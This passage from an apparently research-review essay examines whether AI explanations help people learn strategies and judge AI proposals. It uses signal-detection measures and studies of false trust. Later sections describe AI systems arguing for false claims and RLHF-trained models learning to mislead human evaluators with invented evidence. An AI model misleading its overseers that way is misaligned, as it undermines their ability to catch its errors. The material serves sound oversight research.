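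κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the proportion of statements on which they agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. The correction matters most when an element is rare. Two raters who each tick it at random in 10% of statements will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa will be 0.

People also need a reason to write a full answer. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some participants used an AI assistant for a workplace task. Afterwards, without the assistant, everyone had to summarise the root cause of the problem as if answering a boss who had not yet read their email. The researchers paid for good answers.

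### An experiment in which early losses pay off

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether people could learn a machine's strategy, state it and pass it on. Their 1,155 online participants moved through networks of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players made ten moves in each network and could see only the links leading out of points they had visited.

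The links worth 400 points lay beyond three links that each cost 50. A player who avoided every loss could score at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted the losses could score up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

A machine-learning program found this strategy after a few minutes of training. People rarely found it, because the losses came first and they could not see the large gains that followed.

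The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations contained only people. The other 15 began with five people and three machine players, and had only people after that. Everyone after the first generation went through the same steps:

1. They played two networks alone.
2. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine.
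3. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them, tried the network themselves and compared the results.
4. They played four new networks without help. The next generation could learn from recordings of these games.

Learners therefore saw and copied demonstrations, but nobody explained the strategy to them in words. They described their own strategy in writing before and after the lessons in step 3.

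Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. The strategy survived in every generation in nine of the 15 mixed populations. In the other six, people learned it from the machines, but it died out by the last generation. The table gives average scores estimated from the published models and the share of players in all four later generations who stated the strategy.

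| | Mixed populations | Human-only populations |
|---|---|---|
| Points, first generation of learners | 1,887 | 1,482 |
| Points, last generation | 1,815 | 1,586 |
| Stated the strategy before the lessons | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Stated the strategy after the lessons | 39.8% | 1.9% |

"Survived" is a fairly weak criterion. It means the best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person out of eight was enough. The mixed populations' lead shrank from 405 to 229 points over the generations, partly because one human-only population found the strategy late. But people in the last generation still benefited from machines that had been present only at the start.

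### What the gap between playing and stating can show

Three raters marked whether each of the 2,310 descriptions, two from each participant, mentioned deliberately accepting losses. The raters first practised on 76 descriptions from pilot studies and discussed their disagreements. They then marked the participants' descriptions in shuffled order, without knowing which kind of population each came from. Their kappa was 0.92. The published percentages imply that about a tenth of the descriptions mentioned the strategy, so the raters must have agreed on nearly 99% of the descriptions.

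In the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation stated the strategy. Some of the others may have played it without stating it, but Brinkmann and colleagues report playing and stating separately, as group averages. They have published their data, so another researcher could count the players who did one without the other.

Some people who played the strategy without stating it may have had a skill they could not put into words, while others may not have bothered to describe it. Players' bonuses depended on their own scores and those of the people who learned from them, and they knew the next generation would not see what they wrote. An examiner could distinguish the two groups by paying for good statements, or by following the open question with a direct one, such as "When would you choose a link that costs 50 points?"

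People can also state a strategy without being able to use it. None of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy, but when asked a second time, 5.8% of those in human-only populations (about seven of 120) wrote something that the raters counted as a statement of it. They may have had the right idea but failed to carry it out, or they may have written a vague remark about losses that happened to qualify.

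The yes-or-no mark also gave equal credit to statements of different depth. One player's advice began "Take a loss for the first three moves". Another player also gave the reason, writing that early losses make it possible to earn 400 points on each of the remaining seven moves.

Neither says when the losses stop being worthwhile. With n moves, the best possible score is 400(n − 3) − 150 for a player who accepts the losses and 200n for one who doesn't. Accepting them is slightly better with seven moves (1,450 against 1,400) but worse with six (1,050 against 1,200). Asking people how they would play with only six moves would identify those who had learned only "take every loss you are offered". That rule was enough in the experiment because everyone had ten moves and the researchers had removed the roughly 9% of networks in which it did worse than always taking the largest immediate gain.

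### Having learners teach other people

Learners can pass on only what they remember. If each person in a chain has a 60% chance of learning a strategy from the previous person, the strategy will reach the fourth learner only 13% of the time.

A population can do better than a single chain because its members can choose whom to copy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine, and by the last generation everyone's line of teachers led back to a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a computer simulation, in which strategies found by machines died out if learners chose their teachers at random. For a strategy to survive several generations, therefore, some people must learn it well and a score must identify them, but the typical person doesn't need to understand it. People learning a treatment plan whose results take years to appear would have no such score to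 help them choose a teacher.

The researchers had also adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilots until people could learn the strategy but hardly ever find it themselves. In an early version, participants saw the strategy in writing, but only four out of ten could reproduce it in play or in words. Making the written version more prominent in a later round brought no significant improvement, whereas most people learned the strategy once the researchers had simplified the task. This is weak evidence against written explanations, because each pilot had only about ten people and several things changed between rounds. But since the researchers adjusted the task until people could learn the strategy, the result of nine populations out of 15 is not an estimate of how often people could preserve AI strategies in general.

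Players in this experiment taught by leaving recordings. To test teaching in words, an examiner could have each learner explain the strategy to a beginner, then test the beginner unaided. A comparison group of beginners would spend the same time on the AI's original explanation. The learners should teach without notes so that they can't read the AI's explanation aloud. The beginners should be free to ask questions, which a learner who has only memorised the text will struggle to answer. A beginner's success is more informative than a failure, because a learner may understand the strategy but teach it badly.

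People teach differently depending on what they expect their pupils to face. In one experiment, according to a summary reproduced in National Affairs, people more often passed on procedures when the world was stable, and information about causes and valuable outcomes when it varied. A Nim player who expects the beginner to start from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 every time may teach only which move to make. An examiner who wants to hear the reasons should tell the player that the heaps and the rules may change.

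### Scores with an AI present and without it

People can do well with an AI's help and learn little. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) showed this in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

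Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Independent graders marked the work using a scheme teachers had designed. The table gives average scores calculated from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which adjusts for students' earlier grades and other differences.

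| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores, but students who had used it scored about 5 percentage points lower on the exam (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10), or 17% in relative terms, than students who had only books and notes. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no measurable effect on exam scores.

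Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. Asking people how much they have learned therefore cannot replace testing them.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed learning mainly because students used it as a "crutch". It could also have taught them mistakes, since it gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time. But its users did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when its reasoning on the matching practice problem was often wrong. The evidence on its arithmetic errors is less clear.

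Adults learning something new for work showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The researchers had registered their marking scheme in advance.

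All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but it is about 15% of the total. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without it, though its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, perhaps because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

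How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Twelve asked about concepts or had the AI explain its code, and averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. Another 12 relied on the assistant to write or repair their code and averaged 33%. But people chose how to use it, so the first 12 may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

A quiz is unaided only if people follow the rules. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the recordings, they also saw people working out answers by comparing questions, so they spread the quiz over several pages.

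People might do worse after losing any kind of help, even if they have learned just as much. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment designed to control for this. One group of 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more without it. The comparison group of 318 had a sidebar of worked solutions to earlier problems and lost it at the same point. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), reports that in trials with 1,222 people in total, the AI improved performance at first and then lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

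Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask for AI help may be weaker from the start. This could explain why, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to ask for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked.

Testing supervisors without AI help can also resemble the job more closely than a quiz does. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices spend 90 minutes building a course-enrolment app. The researchers then switch off the AI, plant a timing fault in the enrolment code and give the novices 30 minutes to find and repair it.

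### Testing again after a delay

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study took their quiz soon after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not predict longer-term skill. A later test can show whether it does. For example, people trained by Callaway and colleagues' planning tutor still had their advantage a day later.

The comparison group has to take the delayed test too. In the invented Nim experiment, people who read the AI's explanation averaged 9.0 and those who studied only examples averaged 7.0. If the averages a week later are 7.5 and 6.8, the readers still do far better than guessing, but the explanatory effect has fallen from 2.0 questions to 0.7.

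Taking a test is a form of practice, so people tested immediately may remember more a week later than they otherwise would. The examiner can avoid this by testing a random half of each group immediately and the other half only after the delay. The examiner should also compare how many people in each group return, and ask them whether they looked up or practised the strategy in the meantime.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI improved students' test scores, both immediately and a week later. One study session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that gain. The benefit was smaller after a week. Students with AI did not rate their own knowledge higher than students without it did, so here too self-ratings did not reflect the difference in test scores. Students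 with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the immediate benefit.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes what appears to be the same experiment, which Contractor and Reyes ran with 211 students. The gains were concentrated among students who had used the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

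### Help with a task and explanations of a strategy

These experiments with assistants differ from reading about an unfamiliar strategy. Students could ask GPT Base for the answer to the problem in front of them, whereas someone who reads an explanation of Nim must still work out each new move. The school topics were established knowledge, and Trio was new only to the programmers who took part. We therefore can't use the 17% fall in exam scores to estimate how much an AI's explanation of a new strategy would help or harm.

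The GPT Base result still shows that aided scores can be misleading, since the tool raised students' scores while they used it and lowered their scores afterwards. To measure how much people depend on an explanation, an examiner can test them with it, then without it on equally difficult questions.

The results for people who asked for explanations are encouraging, but those people selected themselves. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned classes to each. Replacing GPT Base's unreliable answers with GPT Tutor's correct hints removed most of the harm, but students who got the hints did no better on the exam than those who had only books and notes.

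Brinkmann and colleagues did not explain the reward-network strategy in words. Ai and colleagues' trial on faulty circuits used AI-written explanations, but tested people straight after the lessons. A new experiment could teach the reward-network strategy to one group with demonstrations, to another with a written explanation and to a third with both, then test everyone without help on the same day and a week later. Only one person in 600 found the strategy without machines to learn from, so almost every success among the taught groups would be due to the teaching.

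## Separating informative explanations from persuasive ones

An explanation can lead people to approve more proposals without being informative, as it did with the beginner who approved all ten Nim moves, both winning and losing. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge an AI's proposals, researchers have to explain wrong proposals as carefully as right ones.

### Explaining wrong proposals as well as right ones

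The basic experiment compares two groups. One sees a set of proposals alone, and the other sees the same proposals with explanations. Half the proposals are wrong, and the researchers don't tell participants which. They record how many right and wrong proposals each group accepts. The design resembles a test with planted faults, except that the second group also sees an argument for each wrong proposal.

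In Nim, a program could propose a move from heaps of 2, 5 and 6. Half the learners would see the winning move, which reduces the heap of 5 to 4, and the other half would see a losing one, which reduces the heap of 6 to 5. The argument for the losing move might read, "This leaves two equal heaps, so you can copy whatever your opponent does." A reader who understands the strategy will notice that the opponent can remove the heap of 2 and do the copying instead.

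Both proposals should concern the same position because AI systems tend to make their mistakes on hard problems. If the wrong proposals all came from harder positions, people might judge them badly for that reason alone.

Researchers can collect wrong proposals that the AI made by mistake, along with the explanations it gave for them. These are closest to what a supervisor will meet, but a strong system may produce few of them. Researchers can also instruct the AI to argue for wrong proposals. This gives them as many examples as they need, though the arguments may be more or less convincing than those the AI gives for its own mistakes. A study that uses both kinds should report them separately.

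A correct recommendation can also come with a bad reason. With heaps of 3, 3 and 5, the program might recommend removing the 5 "because you should always clear the largest heap". Anyone who accepts the move is correct, but a learner who believes the reason will lose from heaps of 2, 5 and 6. Counting how often people accept the program's moves can't detect this problem, so researchers also need to test learners on new positions without help.

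### Measuring discrimination with d′

Suppose that people accept 69% of right proposals and 31% of wrong ones without explanations, and 84% and 50% with them. The explanations may have helped people tell right proposals from wrong ones, or made them more willing to accept any proposal. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, can separate these two effects.

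The theory assumes that each proposal gives a person some impression of how sound it is. Right proposals make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, and the two sets form overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The person accepts every proposal whose impression is above some cutoff. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

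d′ = z(share of right proposals accepted) − z(share of wrong proposals accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. About 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Half lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0.

| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | z (right) | z (wrong) | d′ |
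|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 31% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Informative explanation | 84% | 31% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 1.5 |

The persuasive explanation leaves d′ at 1.0, so people accept more proposals but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They may have lowered their cutoff for accepting, or every proposal may have come to look better by the same amount; both would produce the same results. The third row shows how an informative explanation could raise acceptance of right proposals by just as much without changing acceptance of wrong ones.

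Simpler measures can mislead. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 38 percentage points to 34, and the share of correct decisions falls from 69% to 67%, so both suggest that people got slightly worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Both fall because they depend partly on how readily people accept proposals. But d′ relies on the assumption about bell curves, which may not hold, so researchers should publish the two acceptance rates as well. They also need a rule for people who accept all or none of the proposals of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of proposals.

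The measure needs a lot of data. With 100 independent judgments of right proposals and 100 of wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for a d′ of 1.0 runs from about 0.6 to 1.4.

### False trust in explanations from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used this design with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

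There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text the model produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth read an explanation written afterwards by a different model, which had been told to say why the answer was correct. The last group read arguments for and against the answer. The values of d′ below come from the published acceptance rates.

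| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They argue that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

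Their results only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their d′ was as high as that of people who saw both sides. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, while the other groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%.

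These differences may all be due to chance. The researchers report no significance tests, and each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind. Even if we treat those judgments as independent, the largest difference in d′, between the reasoning trace and the bare answer, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The group shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

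People judging answers to problems they said they could not solve are closest to the position of someone approving an unfamiliar strategy. Among those shown only the answer, 46.7% of judgments were correct, about what guessing would give. Among those also shown an explanation, between 51.2% and 58.9% were correct. On problems whose answer people said they knew at once, the group with no explanation was right 80% of the time.

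Other experiments have shown more clearly that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI whether it is right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but lowered it in the others. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which people screened real entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations alone improved their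 decisions. Adding explanations made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve the results.

### A task on which explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation's effect can depend on the task. Their first two experiments used visual puzzles in which people choose the panel that completes a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation of that answer.

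| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy, but the explanation raised only their confidence. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, some of that rise may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

The second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students with the AI's help got between 53.5% and 60.5% correct, compared with 24.6% for those without it, but no form of explanation did significantly better than the bare answer. When the AI was wrong, students who had read an explanation from a language model found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. Students who saw how likely the AI thought each option was did so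 37.5% of the time, but the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Again each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
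|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations were informative. Students who read them followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Correcting the AI meant choosing the right option, not just rejecting the wrong one, so these figures can't be converted into d′. The published test results for overall accuracy and for corrections are identical to the last digit. Someone probably copied one of them by mistake, so the statistics need checking.

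In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called the pattern in the puzzles the "Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The current paper no longer uses the name and reports that the reduction was not significant.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments. Someone who reads that an answer follows from the second premise can go back and check, whereas a description of a visual pattern has to be turned back into a picture first. The experiments can't confirm this because the explanations for the logic questions also came from a newer AI model. For unfamiliar strategies, an explanation may help people catch mistakes when they can check its steps against something in front of them. People can check the balance of powers in Nim this way, but not a claim like "this move keeps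 up the pressure."

All the students could see the explanation as they answered, so they were not tested unaided. To test learning, researchers could explain some proposals, then take the explanations away and ask people to judge new, unexplained proposals, half of which are wrong. If d′ is higher than in a group that studied the same proposals without explanations, people have learned to tell right proposals from wrong ones unaided.

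### More persuasive wording

Researchers can test whether persuasion is the problem by varying how persuasive the explanations are. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked GPT-4o to predict whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o also explained each prediction in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Of the 320 participants, 80 saw each style of explanation and 80 saw only the predictions. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

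The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read explanations than when they saw only its prediction, but the increase was significant only for the neutral explanations (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated language, which may have put readers off. Toning down the wording therefore does not guarantee a less persuasive explanation, and researchers have to measure its effect on acceptance.

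A further analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement largely in cases where the AI was wrong, and that people who saw only the prediction were better at knowing when to disagree. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. If confirmed, it would explain why more agreement with a mostly correct AI did not make people more accurate.

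### Deliberately deceptive explanations

An AI system could also deliberately argue for something false, because someone has instructed it to or because its training rewarded it for doing so. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much more convincing a false statement becomes when a false explanation accompanies it. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

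| Wrong verdict | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdict alone misled people, and adding the explanation increased the effect by a little under half. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less likely to be misled. Those who said they knew a lot about the topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation.

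Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and one reason to expect the difference is that someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can move only a little further when the AI agrees, but a long way when it disagrees. Comparing false verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem.

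Some deceptive explanations were easier to resist. When the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if true, people rated false headlines 0.35 points lower than when it would have (p = 0.02). The effect on true headlines was not significant. A supervisor can check whether a reason supports a conclusion without knowing the subject, and so can do this for an unfamiliar strategy. This check does not protect against a valid argument that starts from a false claim.

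One of the published trivia examples has the wrong answer key. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation labeled deceptive is actually the honest one. The mistake does not affect the results for headlines.

### Why "I understand it" cannot replace a test

Asking people whether they understand something is much easier than testing them, but people overestimate how well they understand things they have never had to explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People were much less overconfident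 about facts, such as the capitals of countries, and procedures, such as how to bake a cake.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons for the difference. When people can see a device's parts, they mistake what they see for what they know. They may also know what each part is for without knowing how it works. And someone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether they can, while an explanation has no obvious end point where people would discover that something is missing. A fluent explanation of an AI's strategy is likely to create the same illusion, because the reader sees every step and never has to supply one.

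In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for this effect in explanations of AI. They showed people without technical training how much each feature contributed to a model's individual predictions, and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 took part online. Participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined that understanding. They had mistaken explanations of single cases for knowledge of the whole model.

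In Cohen and colleagues' study, students' ratings of their own understanding barely reflected how much a language model's explanations had improved their accuracy. The explanations added nothing on the visual puzzles and 24 percentage points on the logic questions, yet students who read them rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 on the puzzles and 4.40 on the logic questions.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided arguments got the highest share of yes answers, 83.0%, even though a different model wrote them without any information about how the first model reached its answer. The first model's own reasoning traces got the lowest share, 56.5%.

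People who called a trace helpful accepted its answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its answer. With the arguments on both sides, by contrast, people judged better when they found them helpful (64.0% correct) than when they did not (50.9%). Helpfulness ratings may therefore go with better or worse judgment depending on the explanation. In the prediction studies, users' ratings were also of little use to researchers.

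Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test. An examiner could ask Nim learners to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, have them find a winning move from heaps of 4, 7 and 9 without help, and then ask them to rate it again. A large drop would mean the explanation had left them overconfident, which is useful to know if they will have to decide when to ask for advice.

### Explanations optimised for approval

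Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, the training will reward those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. For the questions, they used two sources of human preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned bonuses for correct judgments.

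| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, feedback on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general feedback | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models barely became more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with feedback on the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with general feedback. In the first row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

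*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* casts serious doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. If they are right about the bugs, people's judgments in the original study still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct, but not that standard RLHF causes this.

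AI systems have become very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did, even when the human persuaders chose their topics, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

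The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. This advantage doesn't depend on the information being true, so the study measures how persuasive AI can be, not how informative it is. The same problem could affect explanations, since a reader who gets twenty supporting claims but has time to check only three may accept the conclusion because of the seventeen they didn't check. Researchers should therefore compare explanations of similar length, or give people enough time to check every claim.

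Letting people question the AI may not protect them from being persuaded of a wrong proposal. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, as saying that systems like GPT-4 respond to a challenge by "escalating persuasion". If so, a supervisor who objects to a wrong proposal could end up more convinced of it. Researchers can test this by recording whether people accept a proposal before and after questioning the AI, and reporting the results for right and wrong proposals separately.

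### When persuasion tracks the truth

A reasonable reply is that if an AI is usually right, persuading people to agree with it usually improves their decisions, and it hardly matters whether they understand why. Doctors persuade patients to take medicines on much the same basis.

A persuasive explanation can increase the number of correct decisions without helping people tell right proposals from wrong ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are right. People who accept 69% of the right proposals and 31% of the wrong ones make 690 correct decisions. A persuasive explanation that raises those rates to 84% and 50% increases the total to 806 but leaves d′ unchanged. If only half the proposals were right, the same explanation would slightly reduce the number of correct decisions.

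But the explanation's content contributed nothing to this improvement. It led people to accept 154 more proposals, of which 135, or 88%, were right. Picking 154 proposals at random would have done about as well, since 90% of all the proposals were right. Accepting every proposal unread would have given 900 correct decisions. If the AI is right that often, a supervisor could rely on its track record and skip the explanation. The approval step exists to catch the 100 wrong proposals, and with the persuasive explanation people accept 50 of them instead of 31.

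Persuasion can also track the truth in a stronger sense, if explanations of right proposals convince people more than explanations of wrong ones do. This is plausible because an argument for a false conclusion often needs a weak step, which readers may notice. It seems to have happened with the logic questions. A higher d′ with explanations than without them would show it, if measured on right and wrong proposals that someone has checked independently. Higher acceptance would not show it, nor would higher accuracy when most of the proposals are right.

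The result would hold only for the system and the kind of proposal tested. Further training for approval could make explanations of wrong proposals as convincing as explanations of correct ones, so researchers would have to measure d′ again after each round of training. They can measure it only on proposals whose correctness is known. For a strategy that nobody can yet check, they would have to use simpler cases with known answers and assume that explanations are no more misleading in the hard cases. That assumption is doubtful because readers are least able to find the weak step in hard cases.

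## Deciding what a test result justifies

Whoever appoints people to review an AI's proposals usually has only a few test scores to judge them by. Some reviewers may be fit to approve plans alone, while others may need limits on what they can approve or more training first.

### Reading three reviewers' scores

Suppose three reviewers study an explanation of Nim and then take three tests without help. In the first, they predict a program's move and who will win after it. In the second, they look for winning moves in new positions, ten with heaps and ten with coins on a strip. In the third, they judge 20 faulty plans and 20 sound ones, half of each about heaps and half about coins. The scores are invented.

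| Reviewer | Correct predictions | New cases, heaps | New cases, coins | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| B | 17 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| C | 17 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Reviewer A predicts the program very well and plays well, but approved 12 of the 20 faulty plans. A may be checking whether a plan looks like the strategy without playing out the opponent's replies. A would probably notice if the program started to behave differently, so A could monitor it, but someone else should have the final say on its plans.

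Reviewer B has learned the strategy only in the form the lesson used. Suppose B rejected nine of the ten faulty plans about heaps but only four of the ten about coins. B could then approve plans about heaps, as long as someone else decides which plans are about heaps. Anyone can tell heaps from coins in Nim, but familiar and unfamiliar cases may be much harder to tell apart at work.

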